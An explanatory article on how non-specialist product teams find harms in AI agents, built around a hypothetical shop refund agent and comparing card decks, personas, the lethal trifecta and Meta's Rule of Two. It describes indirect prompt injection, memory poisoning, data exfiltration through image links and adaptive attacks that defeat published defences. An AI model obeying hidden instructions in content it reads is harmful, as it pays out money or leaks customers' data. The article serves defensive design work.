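# How product teams without security training identify harms from deployed AI agents

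## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and who decides it at the design stage

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions or services such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. When an agent goes wrong, it may pay the wrong person or email someone's home address to a stranger, whereas a chatbot error usually results only in bad text.

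Much of what can go wrong with an AI agent depends on what it is allowed to read, remember and do without asking. Product managers, designers and developers usually make those choices before launch, and many of them have no security training. Elicitation methods are procedures for getting the people who design a system to identify possible harms or threats. They include card decks, structured questions, checklists, workshops and software assistants. People disagree about which methods suit agents, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how agents fail.

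### How an agent works

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a language model plus external tools, external data sources, a memory and workflows for planning. These parts run in a loop. Ordinary software assembles a text containing the developers' standing instructions, the goal and whatever the agent has read so far. The model continues that text with a next step, often a request to call a tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces another step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit the developers set.

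Suppose an online shop builds a refund agent to handle customer support. It reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $100, sends replies and keeps notes on customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, finds that the kettle cost $40, calls the refund tool, sends an apology and stores a note about the damage, all without an employee seeing any of it.

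The model only writes a request to move money, and ordinary software carries it out. A developer can build a fixed rule into that software, such as the $100 limit, and no wording in an email can change it.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. If a developer writes a database query in the right form, the database treats anything a customer types as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models offer no such guarantee. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and a shop's instructions and a customer's email are both part of that text.

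Developers label passages by source and train models to give some labels priority over others. This helps, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker is the agent's own user (direct) or whoever supplies the outside content (indirect). The refund agent blurs this distinction a little, since the customer who writes in is both the person the agent serves and a possible attacker. But the agent receives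 the customer's email as content to process, so a hidden instruction in it counts as indirect injection.

Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in 2025. An email containing engineered text could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

It is less clear how often attackers succeed outside the laboratory. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean attacks reach the public databases.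 That may be right, but the count would also be low if most attackers had not tried yet.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely, so he advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the tools. For the refund agent, this means assuming that anyone with an email address can trigger a refund of up to $100. A team that can't accept that risk should change the refund tool, because it can't count on being able to fix the model.

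### Tool misuse, memory poisoning and excess permissions

An agent can do damage even if nobody breaks into a system. In tool misuse, an agent causes harm with a tool it is allowed to use, either through error or because an attacker steered it. A combination of tools can also cause harm, even if each tool keeps to its own restrictions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that fetches sensitive data with one tool and then places it in a reply that a user can see.

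Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in what an agent stores so that it affects later work, whereas an ordinary prompt injection may affect only the current task. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward long after the original source has gone. Someone investigating a bad decision may therefore find nothing wrong with the emails the agent read around that time.

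Excess permissions are access or powers beyond what the agent's job requires. The Australian guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another example, close to the refund agent, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent and gives that component broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can get into account-management functions and, through them, reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

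Excess permissions increase the damage that an injection or an honest mistake can do, though they cause none on their own. The usual advice is therefore "least privilege", meaning each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. The Frontier Model Forum highlights three capabilities that practitioners consider especially dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent has all three and could hardly do its job without them, but the shop can still narrow each one, for example by letting the agent reply only to the email address on the order.

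### Harms, threats and five things that could happen at the shop

A harm is a bad outcome for a person, organisation or group, whether or not an attacker caused it. A threat is a way in which someone could deliberately make a system cause harm. The two words often get mixed up in design meetings, and the confusion has a cost, because a team that looks only for threats has no reason to write down an accident. Five harms from the refund agent show the difference:

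1. **A hidden instruction in an email triggers a refund.** The agent reads an email that contains text written to pass for an instruction from the shop, and it pays for an order that nobody returned. This is an attack. It combines indirect injection with tool misuse.
2. **One customer's data reaches another.** Two customers share a surname, the order search returns both, and the reply quotes the wrong address. Alternatively, someone deliberately asks about an order that belongs to somebody else, and the agent answers because it can open every order in the shop. Security specialists call the second version a "confused deputy": a person without a certain power tricks a system that has it.
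3. **A tool timeout causes a double refund.** The payment service pays the customer, but its confirmation arrives too late. The agent treats the silence as a failure and calls the refund tool again. Nobody attacked anything. If the shop makes 2,000 refunds a day and one in a thousand times out this way, it pays twice for two orders every day.
4. **A false note in memory distorts later cases.** The agent misreads a complaint and records that a customer has a history of fraud, and from then on it refuses that customer's refunds. An attacker could plant a note too, perhaps one recording that a certain customer has approval for refunds without proof of purchase.
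5. **Customers cannot reach a person.** The agent answers every email, including the ones it cannot resolve, and the design contains no route to an employee. Every component works. The people who suffer most are those with unusual problems, or those who find it hard to put a problem in writing.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a human would be unlikely to approve, because somebody left a boundary unclear or a permission too wide. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that teams should examine accidents alongside attacks and treat harms such as overreliance on wrong answers as seriously as technical failures. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, concentrates on attacks, though it counts accidental harm as part of agent security.

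Sometimes the same weakness allows both accidents and attacks. Chhabra and colleagues describe "unintentional" prompt injection, in which an unclear or badly worded request overrides the developers' instructions without anyone intending harm. A customer who forwards a long email chain containing an old message from a shop manager ("please refund this one in full") could accidentally cause the refund agent to issue a refund.

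### Ordinary product choices that decide security

Most of the five harms result from a decision in the product specification, and none requires a mistake that a programmer would recognise as a bug. Mind the Product's *AI agents are your newest product feature* (2026), written for product managers, names four such decisions: which tools the agent has, which sources it may take instructions from, which actions wait for a human, and which data it can see. The author recalls planning sessions in which teams settled all four without anyone realising that they were making security decisions.

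At the shop, these decisions would sound harmless. Someone proposes giving the agent access to the full order database, since customers often forget their order numbers. Someone else suggests letting it issue refunds below $100 without approval, because waiting annoys people. The agent also gets to keep notes on customers, because repeat callers hate explaining themselves twice. Each proposal has a good reason, but each makes at least one of the five harms possible.

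One practitioner's recollections cannot show how common such meetings are. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly during design, but they give no figures either. Interviews with IBM developers show more closely what teams notice. There is much less doubt that these design choices matter for security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security tools, counts writing a policy or configuring a sandbox (a restricted environment for the agent to run in) as human security decisions, on a par with approving a command while the agent runs.

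Product teams tend to rely on human approval as a safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, which leaves only the appearance of oversight. An employee who must approve 300 small refunds in a morning will probably not read the emails behind them. Tighter permissions can also make an agent less useful. An agent that can see only one order at a time is safer, but it is less helpful to a customer who has lost the order number. Weighing these trade-offs is ordinary product work, which is one reason to include product people in the discussion.

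### Threat modelling and its four questions

Security specialists use threat modelling to find what could go wrong with a design, chiefly through attack, and decide what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by 15 practitioners, organises the practice around four questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant and one of the 15, developed the questions over several years. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains their wording and warns that people who rephrase them often lose something.

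1. *What are we working on?* A whiteboard sketch of the refund agent's inbox, model, tools and notes would be a start. Many people ask "What are we building?" instead, and Shostack's own book once put it much that way, as Packt's *How To Use This Book* shows. Shostack now prefers "working on", because "building" invites a team to re-examine the whole system when it could look at the part it is changing this week.
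2. *What can go wrong?* The question avoids the word "threat" on purpose. The broader wording lets more people take part and spares the team a debate over terminology. It also leaves room for the double refund.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The shop might have the payment service reject a second refund for the same order, which would stop the double payment however the agent behaved.
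4. *Did we do a good job?* Shostack means both effectiveness and efficiency. The Manifesto asks whether the job was "good enough", with beginners in mind.

The Manifesto says that everyone can and should do threat modelling, and that it doesn't take innate ability or an unusual mind. Microsoft's security staff likewise call it a shared responsibility of engineering, product and design. OWASP is more cautious about formal methods such as STRIDE, and concedes that methodologies can deter newcomers. STRIDE is a list of six threat types that a team applies to the parts of a system.

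Anyone can understand the four questions, but the second, "What can go wrong?", is hard to answer well. A designer could read it without realizing that an incoming email can act as an instruction. Mind the Product adds that early product meetings are optimistic, and imagining a new feature being turned against its own users conflicts with that mood. An elicitation method has to supply the knowledge designers lack or prompt them to consider misuse.

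### Measuring what a team finds

Researchers who test such methods usually report precision, the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall, the share of all valid threats that a team reported.

Suppose specialists agree that the refund agent's design contains 20 valid threats. One team reports 10 threats, and the specialists accept 8 of them. Its precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A second team reports 30 threats, of which 15 are valid, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%. The second team wasted more of its colleagues' time on false alarms but missed 5 valid threats, compared with the first team's 12. Which team did better depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alarm. For an agent that can move money, most companies would probably accept the extra false alarms.

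Researchers can measure precision with only a judge who can tell valid threats from invalid ones, but measuring recall also requires a complete list of the valid threats. Nobody has such a list for a real system, so researchers use one written by experts, and the recall score depends on what those experts thought to include. If their list contains only attacks, a team that writes "customers cannot reach a person" gains nothing in recall, and its precision may fall.

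## The view that any team can find threats with cards and short questions

The case for lightweight methods rests on comparing them with doing nothing. Shostack (2022), in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, points out that many organisations do no security work at all and consider that good enough. A quick method that misses 12 of 20 valid threats can still be worth using, because many product teams would otherwise never have looked and would have missed all 20.

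People who hold this view think almost any team can find a useful share of the threats to its own product in about an hour, using a deck of cards or a few well-chosen questions.

### Why an hour might be enough

Shostack assumes that people at work accept "good enough" unless something forces them to go further, and that engineers have limited patience for security tasks, so they resist large requests more than small ones. Yet *Fast, Cheap and Good* (Shostack, 2021) describes a common pattern in which security experts try a light process successfully, and the company then builds a heavier one for people with less expertise. The heavier process is often too much for a low-risk project, and its results don't reliably justify the effort.

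Shostack also has a theory about why light methods find flaws. Finding a flaw takes some knowledge of the system and some knowledge of security, in proportions that vary from flaw to flaw. "Light flaws" need little of one or both. For example, functions that open files will often accept a network address too, which can let an attacker feed the system a file from outside. A developer can learn that quickly and then search for every place where the system opens a file. The people who built the system are better at that search than a consultant.

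Indirect prompt injection seems to fit this description. The team needs to know from security that text an agent reads can act as an instruction. Someone then has to list the places where the agent reads text. The refund agent's own team could quickly list the body of an email, its attachments, the order record, and the stored notes on customers.

Shostack leaves open whether flaws in general are like factory products, all much the same, or like craftwork, each one different. Knowing the system matters most if they are much the same, but a team needs someone who thinks like an attacker if each is different. There is some evidence that injection flaws are much the same. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the same type of attack since April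 2023, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The list can't settle the general question, because people who look for one kind of flaw will mostly find that kind.

There is little direct evidence for the theory. One of Shostack's case studies is Security Fictions, a 15-to-60-minute role-playing game in which a researcher plays an enemy of the system and an engineer plays an insider who helps. Players are invited to set ethics aside for a while, which frees them to say things they would normally keep out of a meeting. In one session, a designer with no security background worked out how to impersonate another user with misleading characters, a useful finding but only an anecdote. Shostack calls the work highly preliminary and allows that flaws may be spread evenly across levels of difficulty rather than concentrated among the easy ones. Shostack also designed one of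 the card games under discussion, so this assessment isn't neutral.

A harder worry is that quick security exercises will displace thorough work, because a company may play cards for an hour and consider the job done. Shostack replies that cheap clothes haven't stopped people buying designer ones. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a team can't see the threats it missed the way a buyer can see the quality of a coat.

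Shostack proposes judging methods by their cost, the expertise they require and the quality of their output. The first two are easy to estimate, but quality is difficult. One could count a threat as a good finding if the organisation cares enough to fix it, but a company may leave a serious problem alone because it has more urgent ones, and a bank and a small shop will care about different things.

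### Security Cards: who might suffer, and who might attack

Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), in *Security and Privacy Threat Discovery Cards*, offer a deck of 42 cards for brainstorming. Each card has a photograph on one side and a few questions and examples on the other. The cards fall into four groups, which the designers call dimensions:

- **Human Impact** covers what people could lose, such as money, personal data, relationships or peace of mind.
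- **Adversary's Motivations** covers why someone would attack. Money and revenge are there, but so are boredom, convenience and self-protection.
- **Adversary's Resources** covers what an attacker has to work with, including time, expertise and inside knowledge.
- **Adversary's Methods** covers how an attack might work, from physical tampering to manipulating an employee.

Each dimension also has one blank card, so that a team can add its own theme.

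The University of Washington's classroom guide *The Security Cards* (2013) describes one way to run a session. It is meant for students but also suits developers working on a real product.

1. Someone describes the system, without any security analysis.
2. People form groups of three or four and read at least one card from each dimension in full.
3. Each group sorts the Human Impact cards by how relevant they are to the system. This takes 7 to 10 minutes.
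4. The groups do the same for motivations, then resources, then methods, and afterwards look over all the sorted cards again.
5. One or two groups present each ordering and defend it, and everyone discusses the risks.

Sorting the cards takes roughly 30 to 40 minutes. There is no single correct order. One person may rank a card high because the attack is likely and another because it would be devastating, and the team finds threats as they argue about the ranking.

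Starting with human impact helps people who know nothing about attacks. A designer may have no idea how someone would break into a payment service, but can easily say what happens to a customer who waits three weeks for $80. For the refund agent, the Financial Wellbeing card would probably rank near the top. Among the methods, the Processes card covers the abuse of routine procedures, such as error recovery. Someone who knows that the payment service sometimes times out might then wonder whether a customer could cause a timeout on purpose and collect two refunds.

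Industry rarely uses the cards, according to *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods. The survey describes the deck as a brainstorming technique rather than a formal method.

### Persona non grata: one unwelcome customer

Product designers often invent a typical user, with a name and a set of needs, and design for that person. A persona non grata is an invented user the team does not want. In *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, Cleland-Huang (2014) describes how the need to protect personal data seems so obvious to everybody that people do a cursory analysis and write generic requirements. Having a particular villain in mind makes it harder to write requirements that way.

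Slides from the ACM Princeton Chapter (2021), a local group of the computing society, explain the choice in similar terms: the method makes the problem manageable by giving people a specific attacker to focus on. The team fills in four things. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

1. **Motives.** Rita resells household goods online and wants money. She thinks large shops can afford the loss.
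2. **Goals.** She wants to keep the goods and get her money back, repeatedly, without anyone noticing.
3. **Skills.** She can't program. She writes convincing complaints, has a dozen email addresses and swaps tricks with other people on a forum.
4. **Misuse cases.** These are things Rita would do with the product. She orders twelve items at $90 each from twelve addresses and reports every one broken. Or she pastes in a paragraph from the forum that is supposed to make support agents pay up.

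In the first misuse case, Rita gets twelve refunds totaling $1,080, each under the shop's $100 limit. The shop has no limit on the total. To spot this gap, the team only needed to imagine someone who would bother to request that many refunds, which takes no security training.

Shevchenko and colleagues note that inventing a villain such as Rita concentrates on the motives and skills of human attackers. The method can therefore miss harms that involve no attacker, such as a double refund after an ordinary timeout. A team also finds only the threats that its villain would think of, so it should probably invent more than one villain. According to the same survey, the method is easy to adopt but seldom used. Trials have compared how many threats people find with personas, cards and other methods.

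### Elevation of Privilege and OWASP Cornucopia

Card games add rules about turns, so everyone has to play a card, including the product manager who has never spoken about security. Without those rules, two confident engineers can do all the talking in a meeting.

Shostack designed Elevation of Privilege at Microsoft to draw developers into threat modelling, partly so that experts could spend their time on unusual problems. The deck has six suits, one for each threat type in STRIDE, with cards running from 2 to ace. A session takes about an hour. Someone explains the game in a few minutes, the team spends 5 to 15 minutes drawing the system, and everyone plays a practice round. Then players take turns reading out a card and looking for its threat in the drawing.

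Each card has a hint. For example, the 8 of Information Disclosure describes an attacker who gets information through a search indexer, a logger or something similar. At the shop, a player might ask whether the software keeps a log of every text it assembles for the refund agent. If it does, anyone who can open the log can read customers' addresses and complaints.

A player uses an ace to propose an attack that the other cards don't clearly cover. O'Reilly's *Elevation of Privilege*, an appendix on the deck, recommends that groups decide for themselves how strict to be and suggests going easy on people who aren't security experts. This flexibility matters for agents because the cards are more than a decade old and predate them. For example, a player who thinks of an attack that hides instructions in a customer's email could fairly play an ace.

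OWASP Cornucopia is a descendant of this game. It began in 2012 as a deck for e-commerce websites. There is no single way to play, as OWASP's *Cornucopia* points out, but Agile Stationery, a shop that sells the deck, gives these rules:

1. Shuffle the cards, take out the jokers and a few low trumps so that the numbers come out even, and deal the rest. The trump suit is also called Cornucopia.
2. Pick someone at random to lead with any card that isn't a trump.
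3. The player reads the card aloud and explains how the threat might apply to the product. Nobody discusses fixes yet.
4. The others follow in turn, with a card from the same suit if they have one and any card if they don't.
5. The highest card in the suit wins the round unless someone plays a higher trump. The winner leads the next round.
6. A valid threat earns one point and winning the round earns another. At the end, the team reviews all the threats it identified.

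A lucky deal therefore counts as much as a good idea, which is probably fine for a game meant mainly to get people talking. A bigger weakness is that the players decide which threats are "valid", and if none of them knows much about security, they may reject a real threat or accept an impossible one.

Some teams would rather not play a game. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, puts the six STRIDE threat types on cue cards for a 90-minute workshop. The team sketches its system, uses the cards to brainstorm threats and decides which to deal with first.

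### Playing a card on the refund agent

The shop's designer might hold the 2 of Authentication, the lowest card in its suit. In OWASP's *Threat modeling for everyone everywhere*, the card begins "James can undertake authentication functions without the real user ever being aware", and gives logging in with stolen credentials and resetting a password as examples. The latest release of the deck has new text, so other copies may differ.

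The designer reads it out and is stuck, because customers don't log in to the refund agent; they just email it. A developer then asks how the agent knows who is writing, and it turns out to rely on the sender's address, which anyone can fake. James could write in Maria's name, quote her order number from a discarded parcel label, ask for the reply to go to a "new address" and receive details of her purchase without her ever finding out.

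The table accepts the threat. The designer gets one point and loses the round to a higher card.

A fairly abstract card exposed a real security hole here because it didn't fit. But the designer could not have found it alone, since somebody in the room had to know that a person can fake a sender's address.

### The Agentic AI suit

The main Cornucopia deck is about websites. In *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend*, Johan Sydseter, who works on the project, presents a Companion Edition with six more suits, including one on agentic AI and another on large language models. A team can add a companion suit to the website deck or replace an existing suit with it. The shop could keep Authentication, for instance, since James is still a problem, and replace a suit about parts of the website that the agent never touches.

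Adrian Sroka wrote the agentic suit and linked its threats to STRIDE and to several specialist lists. One is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Another is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced as AI products changed from chatbots into systems that plan and act. The risks it lists include tool misuse and goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's goal.

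Because of these links, a team playing the suit works through attacks that specialists already consider important, which is much better than starting from a blank page. The suit will probably be weaker at finding harms that don't involve an attack, such as a customer being unable to reach a human, because lists of security risks mostly contain attacks.

To use such a card, players need to know what their own agent can read, remember and do, which a product team does know. They also need to know what a phrase like "goal hijack" means in practice, and many won't. Sroka made online pages for the suit, so players can look up a card when they're stuck.

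Sydseter reports that resellers distribute about 1,000 Cornucopia games a year and that more than 500 people a month play online. These figures cover games on agents and other subjects, and they are modest for something intended for every software team. The most detailed account of use comes from Admincontrol, the software company where Sydseter works. In anonymous surveys, staff there rated their satisfaction with the sessions at 4.5 out of 5 and the relevance to their jobs at 4.7. These scores don't measure whether staff found the threats that matter.

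Admincontrol also compared large yearly sessions with short sessions in each development cycle. Fixes from the short sessions took about three months on average, while some problems from the yearly sessions stayed open for almost three years. Part of the difference may come from the kind of problem, since short sessions deal with features that developers are already working on. Still, the comparison supports Shostack's point about small requests, because a list of forty threats tends to sit in a backlog.

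### The lethal trifecta

Two checks for agents are short enough to do during a planning meeting. The first is Willison's "lethal trifecta", which asks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum warns about the same three capabilities. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content and get the agent to send them the private data. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once.

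Each part covers more than a beginner might expect. Untrusted content includes anything an attacker could write that might reach the model, such as incoming email. Even without an email tool, an agent can send out stolen information in the web address of an image it loads or a link it offers the user, so a team that answers "no, it can't contact anyone" may well be wrong.

A team doing the check disregards any filter that is supposed to catch malicious text. Willison distrusts products that promise to stop 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until they find the other 5%. Later research, which he discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), supports this. Fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Attackers who could adapt to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although the original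 reports on most of them had said that almost no attacks succeeded.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. That is a serious omission for the refund agent, because an attacker could use a hidden instruction to make the agent call its refund tool and pay $100 for an order that nobody returned, without stealing any data.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more types of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

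- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A human has to approve its actions, or the team has to find another reliable way to validate them. In a new session, the model starts again without any of the earlier text.

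Meta's examples show how a team might give up one of the three properties. A travel assistant reads the open web (A) and holds the user's private details (B), so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant visits arbitrary websites (A) and fills in forms (C), so it runs in a closed-off browser without the user's accounts. A coding agent can access (B) and change (C) a company's internal systems, so the company filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it.

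The refund agent reads emails from strangers (A), opens order records and uses the payment system (B), and pays refunds and sends replies (C). It fails, so the team has to decide what to give up.

Giving up A would mean reading only messages from trusted senders, which is impossible for a shop. The team could replace emails with a form that has an order number and a fixed list of reasons, but then it would hardly need a language model. Without B, the agent couldn't look up an order. The obvious answer is to give up C by having the agent prepare the refund and the reply for an employee to approve, but this relies on a tired employee with 300 approvals to get through in a morning.

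A fixed rule might do better for some cases. The payment software could pay automatically when the warehouse has scanned the returned item and send everything else to an employee. Nobody can fake that scan by email. The customer with the broken kettle, who has nothing worth returning, would have to wait for an employee.

The three yes-or-no questions prompt a lot of useful design discussion, but they aren't always easy to answer. Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison objected that its diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore change only things that aren't important to its user. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower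 risk".

A product manager could easily make the mistake that Ayzenberg was correcting. When asked whether the agent can access private data or sensitive systems, they might think only of customer records, remove the agent's access to those, and leave the refund tool connected. They would then count two properties and conclude that the agent passes.

Memory also complicates the count, because Meta counts properties within a session, while the refund agent's notes last from one session to the next. A malicious email may have shaped those notes, so a team that counts them as trusted input will get the wrong answer.

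Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes, excess permissions or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in a reply. So it does not cover the double refund or the mix-up between two customers with the same surname, and neither does the trifecta. Both checks help a team decide whether a hidden instruction could do serious damage, but a team that passes either one still has to ask what else could go wrong.

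### When nobody understands the card

The main objection to all these methods is that a prompt helps only people who can interpret it. The Technological Attack card in the Security Cards deck lists "replay attacks" and "relay attacks" among its examples without explaining either. People unfamiliar with these attacks will probably put the card at the bottom of the pile, and those who know them hardly need the reminder.

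Misunderstanding a term can be worse than not knowing it. Willison finds that many people take "prompt injection" to mean typing something into a chatbot to make it say embarrassing things. Developers who believe this often decide the problem doesn't concern them, because they don't much mind if a model embarrasses the company that made it. A team with this misunderstanding could draw a card about prompt injection, discuss it confidently for five minutes and move on without mentioning the refund tool.

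One reply from defenders of light methods is to put someone in the room who can explain the hints. Shostack thinks conversation among the players already does some of this, because people can ask about a hint without much embarrassment when everyone is playing a game. A trained facilitator can do more, and according to Sydseter, one contributor to Cornucopia trained hundreds of people to use it while working at a bank, so a company doesn't need a specialist in every team. But a facilitator who knows enough to correct a team that is confident but wrong is a security specialist, or close to it, and the method was supposed to work without one. It would be fairer to claim that a team needs an hour of such a person's time, where a heavier process would need days.

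The second reply is to write plainer cards. Willison doubts that many people understand "exfiltration", the usual term for smuggling data out, and describes the third part of the trifecta as the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. A team could rewrite most cards in the same way. For example, anyone at the shop could try to answer "Could a customer write something in an email that the agent would treat as an order from us?" without looking up a term.

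Such a question is easy to answer because whoever wrote it already knew about the attack and knew that agents read email. This approach works well for light flaws that recur across products, which is a good reason to write plain cards for the threats that specialists already know. It can't do much for a threat that nobody has yet put on a card, because the team then has only the blank card, the ace and whatever its members happen to think of.

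## The view that teams should look for harm to people, not only for attacks

Four of the five harms from the refund agent can happen without an attacker; the hidden instruction is the exception. A team that looks only for attacks could go through every card in a security deck and still launch a product with most of these problems.

Researchers in design and in responsible AI (work on making AI systems fair and safe for the people they affect) therefore advise teams to start by asking who will use the system, who else it will affect, and what could go wrong for each of them. Teams then consider attacks as one of several causes of harm.

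### Why start with the people

Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, argue that much of the harm from AI products comes more from early decisions about what a product should do and whose needs matter than from technical mistakes. No one in their examples intends harm. A company tunes a recommendation system for engagement and distorts what people read, or a study assistant meant to be helpful quietly takes decisions away from students.

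Designers and product managers make many of those early decisions, and knowing the people affected is part of their job. Someone who has interviewed the shop's customers knows that some of them struggle to describe a fault in writing, which a security consultant probably doesn't know. Acting on that knowledge early is also much cheaper. The team can add a route to an employee by changing a diagram while the refund agent is still a sketch, but a year after launch, when the shop has let half its support staff go, it would have to hire people to make the same change.

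Starting from harm can also help against attacks. If the team writes down "we pay for an order nobody returned", it can look for a control that prevents this whatever the cause. Waiting for the warehouse to scan the return before paying the refund works whether the cause is an honest mix-up, a lying customer or a hidden instruction, and nobody on the team needs to have heard of prompt injection. But this approach only works when the team can work out the control from the harm. Few people who worry about privacy would think of blocking images in the agent's replies unless they already knew that an image's web address can carry data out.

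Teams don't reliably look for harm to people without prompting. In *Tech Footprint Toolkit*, Colombo, Zhu and Pietrzykowski observe that the complexity of digital technology often discourages designers and developers from reflecting systematically on its negative effects. Toolkits are meant to prompt that reflection, and they share much with the security decks. VSD Lab's *Toolkits & creative works* lists the Security Cards next to the Envisioning Cards, an older deck about human values in technology. Both decks draw on value sensitive design, which tries to account for human values from the start of a project.

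### The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues built on the Envisioning Cards to make a toolkit for designers who are still deciding what an AI product should be. Designers can use its three parts in any order.

The AI Capability Library describes eight things AI can do: act, compare, detect, discover, estimate, forecast, generate and identify. Each entry has a short description, two use cases and some design considerations. The library is meant to help designers with little technical knowledge discuss possible harms in terms of what the product would do.

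Each of the 24 Value–Harm Cards covers one human value, with a definition, real examples and questions that link the value to design choices. Fourteen are "Enabled-by-Design" cards, for good experiences a product should support. The other ten are "Safeguarded-by-Design" cards, for protecting people against bad experiences. Designers put cards side by side to see where they conflict. This is the main difference from the Envisioning Cards, which help a team identify values and the people affected but leave any conflict implicit.

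The Value–Tension Map is an empty chart with two axes. The team places one card on each axis and then puts its product ideas where they seem to belong. At the shop, one axis might be autonomy and the other human oversight. The researchers want people to argue about where an idea goes, and they don't treat positions on the map as measurements.

They also deliberately kept AI out of the toolkit because they think a designer who asks a language model which harms matter is delegating the judgment that the exercise should train.

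### What designers made of it

In the first of the evaluation's two phases, 30 design professionals with experience of AI products watched videos about the library and the cards, then rated both on a seven-point scale. The cards scored 6.57 for clarity, 5.87 for usefulness and 6.33 for comprehensiveness. The library scored about the same on clarity and usefulness but significantly lower on comprehensiveness, at 5.73.

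These scores are high, but the participants had only watched someone else use the toolkit. The gap between how useful they found it overall (6.47) and how likely they were to adopt it (5.57) may be more informative. The first version was a separate website, and 26 of the 30 participants were hesitant about leaving their usual software. It also had sliders for scoring a concept on each value, and 21 participants found the numbers arbitrary. One asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust.

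In the second version, the researchers moved everything into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and added a printable copy. They removed the sliders and the summary report based on them, and added the Value–Tension Map, which serves some of the same purposes as the sliders. They also wrote short user guides that avoid the word "evaluate", because participants felt that scoring an idea inhibited discussion.

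Twelve designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes. They spent roughly half of that time inventing an AI product for either student well-being or community life in a city. One designer had sketched a feature that would suggest a break whenever the AI detected stress. After placing the autonomy card beside the one on creativity support, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from the student, and restructured the whole concept. Another had listed trustworthiness as a value. A card prompted this designer to say how the product would achieve it, and the designer came up with audit trails, user controls and clear data policies. Eleven of the 12 produced specific features only after working with the cards.

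Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who turned to the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more changes to their core concept, an average of 3.26 compared with 1.84 for the rest. They take this as evidence that teams should think about harm early. The evidence is weak because the designers chose when to turn to the cards, and those who did so early may have been more reflective. The averages are also puzzling, since whole-number counts from groups of fewer than 12 people cannot average 3.26 or 1.84.

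The study shows that designers change their ideas when they use the toolkit. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether an hour of ordinary discussion would have done as much, and nobody checked the designers' concerns against a list of harms the products could cause. All the participants were designers, and the researchers warn that product managers and engineers may have less patience with a method that deliberately slows them down, especially under a deadline.

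### The human oversight card and the refund agent

In the study, the card on human oversight was one of two that led a designer to stop listing features and ask how months of use would affect a student.

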